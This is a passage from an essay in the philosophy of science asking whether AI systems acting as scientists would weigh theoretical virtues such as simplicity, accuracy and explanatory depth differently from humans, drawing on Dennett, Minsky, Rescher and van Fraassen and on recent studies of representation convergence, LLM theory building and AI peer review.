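In "True Believers" (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined Martians who can predict all human behaviour from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares by telephone and correctly predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have placed the same order through countless other movements, or someone else could have placed it, and the market would have reacted the same way. Dennett argued that if the Martians don't notice this, they have missed a real pattern in the world. In "Real Patterns" (1991) he added that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every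 detail, whether or not anyone has found that description.

A defender of the original argument can correctly point out that the Martians needn't miss the pattern. With unlimited computation, they could simulate the order with every possible finger movement and see that the share price came out the same each time. But they would then have discovered the higher-level explanation themselves. They would know that the price depends on the order and not on the finger movements, and a complete prediction of what actually happened doesn't include that fact.

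The third step is therefore the weak one. Higher-level explanations do make predictions easier to compute, but they also state what an outcome depends on. An inquirer who wanted to know why the price rose would need them, even if one who wanted only predictions could ignore them. Weslake goes further in *Explanatory Depth* (2010), defending an account on which explanations in other sciences can be deeper than those of fundamental physics. The share order shows how this might happen. A calculation of one broker's movements applies only to that broker, but a rule about orders and prices still applies if traders switch from telephones to computers. The equations of physics would cover the change too, but only with a new calculation.

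Ting and colleagues make a similar observation about astronomy. Astronomers know the forces that act in galaxies and can simulate galaxies that look very much like real ones. They still don't regard this as understanding how galaxies evolve, which also requires knowing which features matter and how large-scale structures arise. Ting and colleagues think understanding also includes communicating this knowledge to others, so in their view it needs an audience. But the features that matter to a galaxy's shape are the same whether or not astronomers tell anyone about them.

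### Large but finite machines

Real machines need higher-level explanations even for prediction. The one-litre container of carbon dioxide holds about 6 × 10²³ molecules. Recording the position and velocity of each one would take roughly 3 × 10²⁵ bytes, far more than all the world's disks can hold. Van der Waals's equation gives the pressure from only the volume, the temperature and two constants.

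Large increases in computer speed bring much smaller increases in the detail of weather models. These models divide the atmosphere into boxes. Halving the boxes in every direction makes eight times as many, and the time steps must also be half as long, so the work increases 16-fold. At that rate, a computer a million times faster could shrink boxes 10 kilometres wide to about 300 metres. A cloud droplet is about a fiftieth of a millimetre across, so even this model would have to summarize the droplets with a few numbers.

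How a system behaves limits which summaries of it will work. Temperature is useful because the pressure of a gas depends on the average energy of its molecules and hardly at all on which molecules have that energy. An artificial scientist with no human training would therefore have good reason to find something like temperature. But how many variables to keep depends on how many the inquirer can handle. A doctor might explain a disease with six variables, while a machine could use four hundred. If the machine's explanation still held after changes in diet or treatment that made the doctor's fail, it would be the deeper one, even if doctors had to run it to learn what it implied for a patient.

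## Is there reason to expect artificial scientists to favour different virtues?

Suppose a medical team and an artificial scientist have the same patient records and must choose between two theories of a disease. The short theory uses six variables and predicts correctly for 90 per cent of new patients. The long one uses four hundred and is right for 93 per cent. The team prefers the short theory and the machine prefers the long one. Their standards could differ in three ways:

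- Weighting: they agree on how much simpler the short theory is, but the team thinks this is worth three points of accuracy and the machine doesn't.
- Measurement: they care equally about simplicity but measure it differently. The machine already has a compact internal code for a pattern across the four hundred variables, so the long theory is the shorter one by its count.
- List: the team counts something that the machine leaves out altogether, such as elegance. Or the machine counts something the team never considered, such as how easily a thousand processors can share the calculation.

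Human and artificial scientists could differ in how they measure a virtue, how much weight they give it, or whether they count it as a virtue at all, and the way to address a disagreement depends on which difference is behind it. Translating between their two languages might remove a difference in measurement. A difference in weighting may reflect the resources each side has. If they recognise different virtues, they have to argue about whether elegance, for example, is a reason to prefer a theory.

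A virtue with a weight of zero is still on the list, though it can look as if it is missing. For example, a computer that ignores running time while it has plenty of power would start to take it into account when its battery was failing, so running time was on its list all along.

### Minsky's argument from shared limits

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that people could converse with aliens who wanted to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways. He reasoned that every problem solver has limited space, time and materials, so any intelligence will come to favour economical ideas.

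Minsky also thought that simple, useful ideas are so rare that different minds would find the same ones. He and his student Daniel Bobrow had examined thousands of the simplest possible computer programs. Most of them stopped, erased their input or repeated themselves forever. The few that did anything interesting all did a kind of counting. He inferred that any mind searching through simple processes would soon come across arithmetic.

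Minsky called his own arguments "very weak", but they do give a good reason to expect every real inquirer to count economy as a virtue. They are less help in predicting how inquirers will weight their virtues, because inquirers have different amounts of resources such as memory and time. A machine with plenty of memory and little time might economise by storing the sines of a million angles, while one with little memory would economise by keeping a short formula and calculating each sine when needed. The experiment with small programs also depends on its notation, which was Alan Turing's. A program for counting is probably short in any convenient notation, but we can't assume the same of a theory of the immune system.

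### Natural abstractions

If different minds used the same concepts, they would have short names for the same things and would mostly agree on which theories are simple. The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, gives a reason to expect shared concepts. Its three claims are that in most physical systems only a small summary of the details matters to anything far away, that those summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, and that many other kinds of mind would learn roughly the same concepts.

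Two equal stars illustrate the physical part. Compare their combined pull with that of one star of the same total mass at their midpoint, measured along the line that passes through both:

| Distance from the midpoint | How much stronger the two stars pull |
|---|---|
| The gap between the stars | 122% |
| 5 times the gap | 3% |
| 50 times the gap | 0.03% |

A distant astronomer can replace a pair of stars with a single number, their total mass, and so can a distant machine, however its mind works. But an inquirer close to the stars needs the mass and position of each star. What counts as "far away" therefore depends on where the inquirer is and what it wants to know. For example, a system that designs individual molecules needs details that a doctor can safely ignore.

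The hypothesis supports convergence in measurement, at least between inquirers working at similar scales. It doesn't imply that they give virtues the same weight, since two physicists who share the concept of mass can still disagree about how much accuracy to give up for a simpler equation. There is also some evidence that many minds won't find the natural concepts. The network that predicted orbits well from a hundred past positions had formed a better representation of the ellipse than of the force that produces it.

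### Do neural networks come to represent the world alike?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT published a related claim about neural networks, the Platonic representation hypothesis. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, which we can think of as the input's position on a map with many dimensions. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours on an image network's map, then the ten nearest neighbours of its caption on a language model's map. If three of the ten match, the score is 0.3. More capable language models had maps that matched those of image networks more closely. They concluded that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

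Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which similarity scores can rise without real convergence. Some scores increase because larger networks use more numbers to represent each input. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to score highly by luck. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures were no longer paired with their own captions, repeated the whole comparison and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

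After the correction, the correlation between similarity and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure of the map's overall arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. With more capable language models, the networks agreed more about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the global measures of agreement between networks depended on distances and the local ones didn't, which may explain why networks seemed to agree locally but not globally. The paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It joins all the points on each map with the shortest possible set of links, then counts the links that both maps share. By this measure, too, agreement generally grew with the models' capacity. When the lengths of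 the links also had to match, agreement weakened and the trend flattened. So these networks seem to relate the same things to each other, but not equally closely.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) raises the most serious objection, that 1,024 pictures are too few. In such a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be any other car because nothing is closer. With millions of pictures, the image network's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the average overlap between ten-item neighbourhoods fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but pairs of image networks and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between images and text also held steady when the researchers set the neighbourhood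 at 1 per cent of the collection. The two kinds of network grouped items into similar broad categories but arranged the details differently.

Longer captions helped, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. When Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with newer language models, those with better scores on reasoning tests did not match the image network more closely, contrary to the original trend. However, they kept the image network fixed, so language and image models might still converge if both improved together. An image and its caption also contain different information, so two artificial scientists reading the same instrument might agree much more.

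*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test with scientific systems. It compared 59 models, whose inputs included molecules written as strings of symbols, atoms in three-dimensional space and protein sequences. Among the models that predict a material's energy, the more accurate ones had representations closer to the best model's. This gives some support to the idea that success leads to shared concepts. But one model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well even though its representations only weakly resembled those of the other good models, so success didn't require the common representation.

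Agreement between models can also be a shared failure. When Edamadaka and colleagues tested models of materials on large molecules unlike those in their training data, nearly all of them performed poorly and produced very similar representations that lacked important information. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence, since some of the similarity may come from spurious correlations.

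All of this evidence concerns representations, and scientists who share a representation can still prefer different theories, just as two chemists can share the periodic table and disagree about a reaction. The studies mainly support partial convergence in measurement. If machines share our broad categories, theories stated in those categories should be short for both them and us. But rival theories often differ in fine detail, where the networks' representations agree least.

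### Rescher's other sciences

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued for the opposite conclusion in *Extraterrestrial Science*, which appears in the same book as Minsky's essay. He held that a science depends on the bodies, environment and culture of those who practise it. For example, beings who never encountered a lodestone or an electrical storm might have no reason to develop a theory of electromagnetism. He thought we should presume that a remote alien science would be inaccessible to us.

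Rescher argued that different inquirers can arrive at different sciences even though they all study the same world, because science comes from an interaction between nature and the inquirer. Different inquirers ask different questions, and they get answers only to the questions they ask.

Rescher's argument is convincing about the content of science. A species in a dark ocean could know a great deal about currents and nothing about planets. But its physicists might still want accurate predictions, guard against overfitting and reject contradictions. Different evidence and topics don't require different virtues. The argument better supports a difference in how virtues are measured, because beings with different concepts would find different theories short. Their needs could also affect how they weight the virtues. A species that had to escape sudden currents might prefer a rough forecast now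 to a precise one an hour later.

Current artificial scientists are also much less alien than Rescher's beings. They learn from human papers, and people built the instruments that supply their data. His argument would apply more strongly to systems that chose their own questions and designed their own sensors over many generations.

### Who counts as an observer?

Senses matter in another way for van Fraassen, who thinks that science aims at truth only about what is observable. Paul Churchland challenged him by imagining creatures born with an electron microscope over one eye, who can see viruses. A human biologist with an ordinary electron microscope could get the same images and hold the same theory of viruses. Yet on van Fraassen's view, accepting the theory commits the creatures to believing in viruses but allows the biologist to stay agnostic. Churchland thought that a difference in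 anatomy couldn't justify this difference in belief. He concluded that virtues such as simplicity and explanatory power must be able to support belief in things we can't observe.

Van Fraassen replied that "observable" means observable by members of our epistemic community, the group whose observations count as our own. We could treat the creatures as reliable instruments, whose reports would be like readings from a microscope. Or we could accept them as members, and viruses would then count as observable.

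An artificial scientist that takes in a microscope's signal directly presents the same choice. If the scientist belongs to our community, then what it detects is observable, and an empirically adequate theory has to be right about viruses. If it is an instrument, the theory only has to be right about the readings. Both communities value empirical adequacy, but they measure it over different parts of the world. The argument therefore supports only a difference in how empirical adequacy is measured, and only for people who accept van Fraassen's distinction. Even then, the human biologist and the creatures could work with the same theory of viruses and disagree only about how much of it to believe.

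Van Fraassen's view allows different lists of pragmatic virtues. If explanatory power and simplicity matter because of what users want from a theory, a community that wants something else could omit both virtues without misjudging the evidence.

### Humphreys on the machine's point of view

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that existing computers are displacing human standards. In Ratti's (2026) reconstruction of the argument, in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, a telescope extended human sight, but people still described what they saw in their own terms. In computational science, the machine also constructs the representation, which can "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise", in Humphreys's words.

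In psychiatry, for example, specialists can choose a feature such as cortical thickness, measure it on a brain scan, and give the number to a program. A deep neural network can instead construct its own features from the raw scan. It may spread one feature over many nodes and use each node for many features, so a single part of the network need not correspond to any concept psychiatrists have a word for.

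This doesn't have to displace anyone as long as people can translate the machine's representations into their own concepts. Humphreys thought opacity sometimes makes such translation impossible. He called a process essentially opaque to an inquirer if the inquirer's nature prevents it from knowing all the steps that matter. Some of a network's representations might even refer to real aspects of the world that humans can't interpret.

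If he is right, a person and a machine could both look for simple theories and have no way to compare their results, because neither could restate the other's theory in its own language. Translation couldn't remove this difference in measurement, but the difference wouldn't show that the machine favoured a new virtue or gave less weight to accuracy than we do. A machine might also find a geologist's trained ability to recognise rocks by sight just as hard to translate.

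### Ratti's reply, and the values that tools carry

Ratti thinks Humphreys overstates the problem, because opacity is an obstacle to only some goals. Cancer biologists want to know the mechanism of a tumour, and a large network is a poor source of mechanisms because nobody can match its parts to the entities and activities in a cell. But they also want to sort tumours into types, and they can check a network's classifications against clinical and laboratory measures without knowing how it represents a tumour.

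He also argues that the internal representation is only one part of a machine-learning system. People choose the problem, the data and the measure of success, and in doing so they have to make their own values precise. Take two models that look for 150 tumours in a set of scans:

| | Tumours found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 135 | 90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

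Precision is the share of the model's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of tumours that it finds. A standard way to combine them is the F-beta score:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, both models score 0.72. With β = 2, which counts recall more heavily, B scores 0.82 and A scores 0.64. With β = 0.5, which favours precision, the scores are reversed. Somebody has to choose β, and Ratti argues that the seriousness of each kind of mistake can guide the choice. Two hospitals that both want good predictions may therefore measure them differently. A hospital that can check an alarm with a quick second scan has reason to choose B, while one that can check it only by surgery may do better with A.

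This reply works best when people build the system. An artificial scientist that selects its own data and decides how to score its models would make many of the choices that Ratti relies on to keep human values in control. People would still set its overall goal, but a goal such as "find the best model" does not specify β.

Ratti accepts that tools also influence the scientists who use them. He borrows the philosopher Hans Radder's idea that a technology works properly only if the people around it behave in certain ways, so using it commits them to certain norms. Molecular biologists traditionally aim to explain mechanisms. Machine-learning models are good at prediction and classification, so biologists who adopt them have a reason to choose questions that call for prediction or classification and to judge answers by how well they predict or classify. Ratti suspects that every scientific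 method has some influence like this.

This argument is about how much weight scientists give each virtue. Biologists could keep listing mechanism among the marks of a good theory while letting it influence their choice of projects less and less. The change would be easy to miss because nobody would have to decide that prediction matters more. Artificial scientists could also come to favour prediction if predictions are the easiest results for them to produce and score. Ratti argues from the example of cancer research and doesn't measure how far the field has moved, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

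### Could the list itself differ?

None of these arguments gives much reason to expect a different list of evidential virtues. A machine could drop elegance if elegance matters only because people enjoy it, but it would still need to avoid contradictions and theories contrived to fit their data.

A good inquirer may need fewer qualities than philosophers have supposed. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman examine the claim that AI systems can't make discoveries because they lack competence in a field, awareness of their own limits or general knowledge. They reply with the case of Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who discovered the first pulsar in 1967 as a second-year doctoral student. She noticed a strange, regular signal from a radio telescope and kept investigating it, though she couldn't yet explain its significance. Duede and Friedman conclude that philosophers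 have mistaken common features of human discovery for requirements of discovery. Someone could make the same mistake about theoretical virtues by treating whatever human scientists admire as necessary for science.

A machine might also add to the list of virtues. Suppose it identified a feature of theories that no person could recognize, and theories with that feature passed 80 of their next 100 tests, compared with 50 of 100 for similar theories without it. People would then have evidence that the feature predicted success, and they could add it to their own list even if they needed the machine to detect it. A new evidential virtue would therefore make human and machine standards differ only until people had checked its record.

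### When two inquirers should choose differently

A person and a machine may disagree because one of them has misread the evidence or has a different aim, so disagreement alone doesn't show that both are reasonable. A clear case of rational divergence requires two inquirers with the same evidence and aim who should still prefer different theories because they need different resources to use a given theory.

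Imagine an ecologist with a pocket calculator and an artificial scientist that both want to forecast correctly which of 1,000 lakes will have a toxic algal bloom. They have the same records and forty hours to finish. Both have tested two formulas and agree on the results:

| | Correct forecasts | Ecologist's time per lake | Machine's time per lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short formula | 90% | 1 minute | Under a second |
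| Long formula | 98% | 10 hours | Under a second |

The ecologist can cover all 1,000 lakes with the short formula in under 17 hours and should get about 900 right. She would have time to use the long formula on only four lakes, or on two if she used the short one for the rest. The machine can use the long formula on all 1,000 and should get about 980 right. So the ecologist should use the short formula and the machine should use the long one.

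The ecologist and the machine differ in how they weight the same virtue. Both count ease of calculation as a virtue and measure it in minutes, but it matters a lot to the ecologist and hardly at all to the machine. They agree about the lakes, because both believe that the long formula is more accurate. If they disagreed about that too, the difference in how long calculations take them couldn't explain it, and we would have to look for a difference in their background assumptions or a mistake.

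The difference also has little to do with one of them being human. If the ecologist had a laptop that could run the long formula in a second, she should switch to that formula for her forecasts.

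## What do today's AI systems favour when they build and judge theories?

The artificial scientist that forecast algal blooms chose the long formula because it had the computing power to run it. Real AI systems may have preferences unrelated to their resources. Large language models learn from human writing, and developers then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. A model might therefore write elaborate theories because it can handle them easily, or because people rated such theories highly. Researchers have started to compare models with scientists, both in the theories they build and in their judgments of other people's work.

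### Ninety-eight theorists and one benchmark

Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, asked 25 language models, 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students to predict which academic papers discuss racial or gender inequality, and explain why. The human participants came from fields as different as psychology and operations management, and 17 of them had published on racial or gender inequality. The models came from seven developers and included versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

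A paper counted as discussing racial inequality if its title or abstract contained a term from an expert list, such as "racial bias". The researchers recorded 13 features of each paper, including whether it appeared in a social science journal, the estimated share of women among its authors, and how often the news had mentioned inequality in the previous three years. Each contributor chose the five features they thought most important and said whether each made a paper more or less likely to discuss racial inequality. They also chose three pairs of features in which they expected the effect of one to depend on the other. They explained their choices in writing and, for the single features, drew a diagram of causes and effects.

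The researchers compared these answers with patterns in about 80,000 papers for race and 95,000 for gender. They fitted 1,000 random forests, which are collections of decision trees, to different samples of the papers. They kept the five features and the three pairs (out of 78 possible pairs) that most consistently ranked as the best predictors, and used a second statistical method to find the direction of each association. For single features, a contributor's accuracy score works out as

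accuracy = (top-five features with the right direction − top-five features with the wrong direction) / 5

Someone who picked four of the benchmark's five features but got one direction wrong would score (3 − 1)/5, or 0.4. For pairs, the divisor is 3. Random guessing scores 0 on average. The last two columns of the table show the score of each group's combined answer, which is the average of its members' predictions.

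| Task | Average human | Average model | Humans combined | Models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, pairs | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, pairs | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

The average model beat the average human at predicting single features for gender and, by a wide margin, pairs of features for race. The other two differences between the averages are small enough that they could be due to chance. Nearly everyone failed at predicting pairs for gender, though the topic experts did a little better, averaging 0.118.

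People and models also made some of the same mistakes. The share of women among a paper's authors was one of the best predictors of whether it discussed race, but only 18 of the 98 contributors chose it. Only 6 chose the share of Asian authors as a predictor of papers about gender. People and models apparently expected racial features to predict racial topics and gender features to predict gender topics. Models that had learned their expectations from human writing would make this mistake too.

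### More elaborate, but no more accurate

A contributor's diagram might say that a larger share of women authors leads to more interest in inequality, which leads to more papers about gender. This is one causal path. "Interest in inequality" is a latent variable, a concept that the contributor added and that isn't among the 13 features. The models' diagrams had more of both, and their explanations were more than twice as long. After the contributors had seen the benchmark results, they could revise their theories, and the models' theories became more elaborate still:

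| Average per theory | Humans, before | Humans, after | Models, before | Models, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal paths, race | 5.18 | 5.09 | 6.64 | 8.28 |
| Causal paths, gender | 5.24 | 5.11 | 6.80 | 8.56 |
| Latent variables, race | 2.15 | 2.03 | 5.16 | 6.72 |
| Latent variables, gender | 1.94 | 1.94 | 5.52 | 7.28 |
| Words, race | 126 | 132 | 273 | 320 |
| Words, gender | 120 | 125 | 301 | 358 |

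Contributors with more complex theories did not predict significantly better in either group, but their theories got higher marks for quality. Two professors rated samples of 160 and 80 theories, and the language model GPT-5.5 rated all 784, without knowing who had written them. The professors' ratings agreed closely with GPT-5.5's, with a correlation of 0.82. GPT-5.5 gave higher ratings to theories with more paths or more words, whether a person or a model had written them. Complexity doesn't explain the whole difference between the groups, because the models' theories still scored between 2.2 and 2.7 points higher on a ten-point scale when Li and colleagues compared theories at the same level of complexity.

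Li and colleagues conclude that the models' complexity was partly ornamental and that people theorised more efficiently. Human theorists scored 0.115 points of accuracy per causal path, compared with 0.086 for the models, and 0.187 per latent variable, compared with 0.102. These ratios are less informative than they look, because if extra paths make no difference to accuracy, whoever draws fewer paths gets the better ratio. For example, two theorists who both score 0.4, one with four paths and the other with eight, get 0.1 and 0.05 per path.

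The word "ornamental" also goes beyond the evidence. Every contributor predicted exactly five features and three pairs, so an extra latent variable could help explain a prediction but couldn't add one. It couldn't cause overfitting either, because it didn't give the theory another adjustable number to fit to the data. If the models had named the right intermediate causes, their theories would hold under more interventions and would be deeper in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, but they wouldn't score higher for it on a benchmark made of correlations. The study shows that the extra structure didn't improve these predictions, but it doesn't show whether it was true.

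The figures are also averages, and scientists differ widely. A model that draws seven paths where the average person draws five may still be within the range of respectable human practice that Kuhn described.

### Revising after a mistake

Li and colleagues measured how far contributors revised their theories by comparing each contributor's first and second explanations. They used a program to turn each explanation into 3,072 numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the distance between the two. The models revised more, with an average distance of 0.145 compared with 0.102 for people.

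But only the human revisions depended on how wrong the first predictions had been. For people, the slope relating revision to error was 0.105, so someone whose predictions scored 0 would revise by about 0.1 more than someone with a perfect score. That difference is about as large as the average human revision. For the models, the slope was 0.015, which is indistinguishable from zero, so models revised their theories by about the same amount whether they had predicted well or badly.

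Li and colleagues suggest that the models may have treated the second round as a new writing task with a longer prompt, rather than as a chance to correct a belief. Some of the distance may also be rewording, since a model writes each answer from scratch, while a person can keep a paragraph they are satisfied with. Either explanation makes it hard to call the models open-minded. A scientist who drops a theory because it failed is responding to accuracy, and the models' revisions in this study showed no sign of that.

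### Less variety among the models

The models' theories were more alike than the human ones. On average, human theories were 2.4 times as far from the centre of their group as the models' theories were from theirs. Before anyone saw the benchmark results, a clustering program placed 92 to 100 per cent of the models' theories in a single cluster, depending on the task. It could cluster only 10 to 18 per cent of the human theories and treated the rest as outliers. Seeing the results made the human theories more similar, but at least 68 per cent remained outliers.

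Variety helped the human group because different errors partly cancel when predictions are averaged. On single features for race, averaging raised the human score from 0.411 to 0.584 but the models' score only from 0.416 to 0.475. The human advantage on single features also held when the researchers compared groups of equal size. On pairs for race, the models still scored higher after averaging, though that difference could be due to chance.

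The choice of models probably explains some of the similarity. Nine of the 25 models were versions of ChatGPT and five were versions of Claude, while the human contributors came from more than twenty institutions. A fairer test of variety might compare the models with people who all trained in a few laboratories.

Li and colleagues call their project a single case study. It covers one topic, and its benchmark consists of correlations rather than causes. They did not plan several analyses in advance, including those linking complexity to accuracy, error to revision, and diversity to the gains from averaging. The fixed format may also have suited the models. Li and colleagues consider whether the human contributors made too little effort, but the median time spent on the survey was 2.15 hours.

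### Networks that learned physics without reading about it

All 25 models were trained on much of the same human writing, which could explain why they agreed. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, removed that influence by training small neural networks only on simulated motion. Each network had to predict an object's acceleration from its position and velocity. For each physical system, such as a spring or a pendulum, the network learned a function S that assigns a number to every combination of position and velocity. It then calculated the acceleration from S using a single formula shared by all the systems. The researchers supplied 172 possible terms for this formula, and the network learned how much weight to give each one.

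Textbook physics offers two ways to do this. In the Hamiltonian approach, S is the kinetic energy plus the potential energy. In the Lagrangian approach, it is usually the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. For a simple spring with its constants set to 1, the two functions are

Hamiltonian: S = ½y² + ½x²

Lagrangian: S = ½y² − ½x²

The Hamiltonian rule for the acceleration is minus the slope of S with respect to x, which gives −x. The Lagrangian rule here is the slope of S with respect to x, divided by the second derivative of S with respect to y. The slope is −x and the second derivative is 1, so this rule also gives −x, and no measurement of the spring could favour one theory over the other.

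Fu and colleagues mainly varied the random numbers from which each network started. When they trained 50 networks separately on the same system, the networks ended up with very different weights, but their calculations were strongly correlated once the researchers extracted the main pattern. Most of the networks had learned much the same theory but encoded it differently.

The networks used more terms than they needed. One network trained only on the spring gave significant weight to 42 terms, although −x would have been enough and the training method penalised extra weight. Many of the terms were duplicates, because for a spring they differ only by a constant factor. More varied data removed some of this redundancy. Another network at first used 20 significant terms for the spring, but only 6 once it was also trained on a pendulum, gravity and a spring obeying Einstein's relativity.

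After training on only the spring or the pendulum, more than 90 per cent of the networks had a function that resembled the Hamiltonian, but most shifted towards the Lagrangian as the systems got harder. For a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another, the Lagrangian matched the networks' calculations with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for the Hamiltonian. Fu and colleagues give a qualified yes to the question in their title.

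The main qualification is that the Hamiltonian approach needs an object's momentum, but the networks received its velocity. The two are equal for the simple spring but not under relativity. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of coordinates prevented the Hamiltonian from fitting the data well, so the switch is unsurprising. The experiment therefore shows networks agreeing when the data and the available terms leave little choice, but it doesn't show which theory they would favour if both fitted equally well in every system.

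When the researchers started with the harder systems, the networks relied more on other terms. Two artificial scientists with identical data could therefore develop different theories if they received the data in different orders, as human scientists can.

Newer systems work on real phenomena. Li and colleagues describe two from 2026, AUTOCOG and Auto-Psych, which design psychology experiments and run them on human volunteers largely by themselves. The systems have rediscovered and improved on known theories, including one about what makes a series of coin tosses look random. But neither project compared its system with human theorists in the same position, so we can't tell from them whether the systems' preferences differ from ours.

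### What AI reviewers criticise

Another way to find out what a system values is to ask it to judge other people's work. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, gave three models 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. A third of the papers had been rejected, a third accepted as posters, and a third accepted as talks, which are harder to get. The table shows the median ratings:

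| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, averaged for each paper | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones, but none distinguished posters from talks. The human reviewers had an unfair advantage because the conference used their ratings to make its decisions, and because averaging several reviews allows finer distinctions than a single review does. Compared with the human reviewers' written criticisms, the models' were more often about too few comparisons with existing methods and less often about the computing power a method needed.

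A larger study, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers. Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity than people did, by as much as 20 percentage points. Several devoted 8 to 13 points more to reproducibility, which is whether a paper gives enough detail for others to repeat the work.

Clarity matters because readers have limited patience, and computing cost matters because users have limited budgets. These are pragmatic virtues, while comparisons and reproducibility help to establish whether a claim is correct. The models' criticisms therefore lean towards evidential virtues. This may be because models don't tire of reading, but it may also be because a reviewer can ask for more comparisons or detail in almost any paper without understanding it well. Such requests can make a review look rigorous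 while adding little. So can repeating limitations that a paper's authors have already admitted, which language models were 4.5 times as likely as people to do, according to an earlier finding cited by Li, Xiong and colleagues.

The models also differ so much, especially in generosity, that it makes little sense to speak of one machine standard for papers. On a ten-point scale, Llama-3.3-70B rated papers from one conference 2.4 points higher than the human reviewers did, while GPT-5.4 was about half a point harsher than people on two of the three sets of papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model contained phrases such as "highly recommend", compared with 16 of 50 by GPT and 44 of 192 by people. GPT's reviews also referred to specific figures, tables and equations more often than human reviews did.

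*LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that several language models, acting as reviewers, gave higher scores to papers written by language models than to papers written by people. The researchers then asked human judges to compare 15 pairs of papers on matching topics, one by a person and one by a model, for which the AI reviewers' scores differed most. The judges considered the human paper better in 56.7 per cent of cases and the model's paper better in 33.3 per cent. The sample is small and limited to the most extreme cases, so the percentages are weak evidence about typical papers. Still, they suggest that AI reviewers sometimes reward a quality in AI writing that people don't value.

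In the inequality study, by contrast, the professors also preferred the models' theories. The length of the texts may explain the difference. Experts can check little in a 300-word theory besides how well it reads, but in a full paper they can also find weaknesses in the methods and results.

### Correct but dull

NDTV Profit reports that the physicist Matthew Schwartz found Claude's research results often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable. In a 2026 guest post for Anthropic, which develops Claude, he described using it to produce 36 manuscripts in 18 fields in three months, after looking for problems that suited its strengths, such as calculation and fast reading. An ecologist warned him that one of the results would "be met with a shrug", then helped him turn it into a better model. Schwartz concluded that Claude can't be trusted to judge what is interesting and that scientists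 have to supply the taste themselves.

This is one user's account, and Schwartz admits that he tends to agree with Claude in fields he doesn't know. But it suggests a weakness that accuracy scores would not reveal. How interesting a result is depends partly on its fruitfulness, which nobody can score when a theory first appears. It also depends on what scientists in the field already know and want to find out, which is often missing from published papers.

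Zahavy's argument about Einstein is part of a broader claim that language models don't make explanatory leaps from sparse data. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* makes a similar argument about AI systems trained to reduce prediction errors. In the early twentieth century, Hendrik Lorentz's and Albert Einstein's theories fitted the known measurements of light about equally well. Lorentz kept the ether, the invisible medium thought to carry light, and added the assumption that objects shrink as they move through it. Einstein did without the ether. A system that judged theories only by prediction error would have had no reason to prefer Einstein's, which later led to E = mc².

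The essay also describes William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London and found them more common on low ground. He blamed bad air, which he thought collected there, but the low districts were also closer to the contaminated Thames. An AI trained on his records could have predicted deaths well from elevation without discovering that water was the cause, because Farr had organised his data around air.

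This argument works well against a system confined to a fixed set of variables. But language models are trained on text about many sets of variables and can suggest variables missing from the data. In the inequality study, they added latent variables more often than people did. However, the examples in the study's coding instructions are familiar concepts, such as interest, awareness and perceived legitimacy, and adding one of those is a much smaller step than giving up the ether. Neither that study nor the physics experiment counts for or against Zahavy's claim, because one supplied 13 features and the other 172 terms, which left little room for a bigger step.

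### Whose taste is it?

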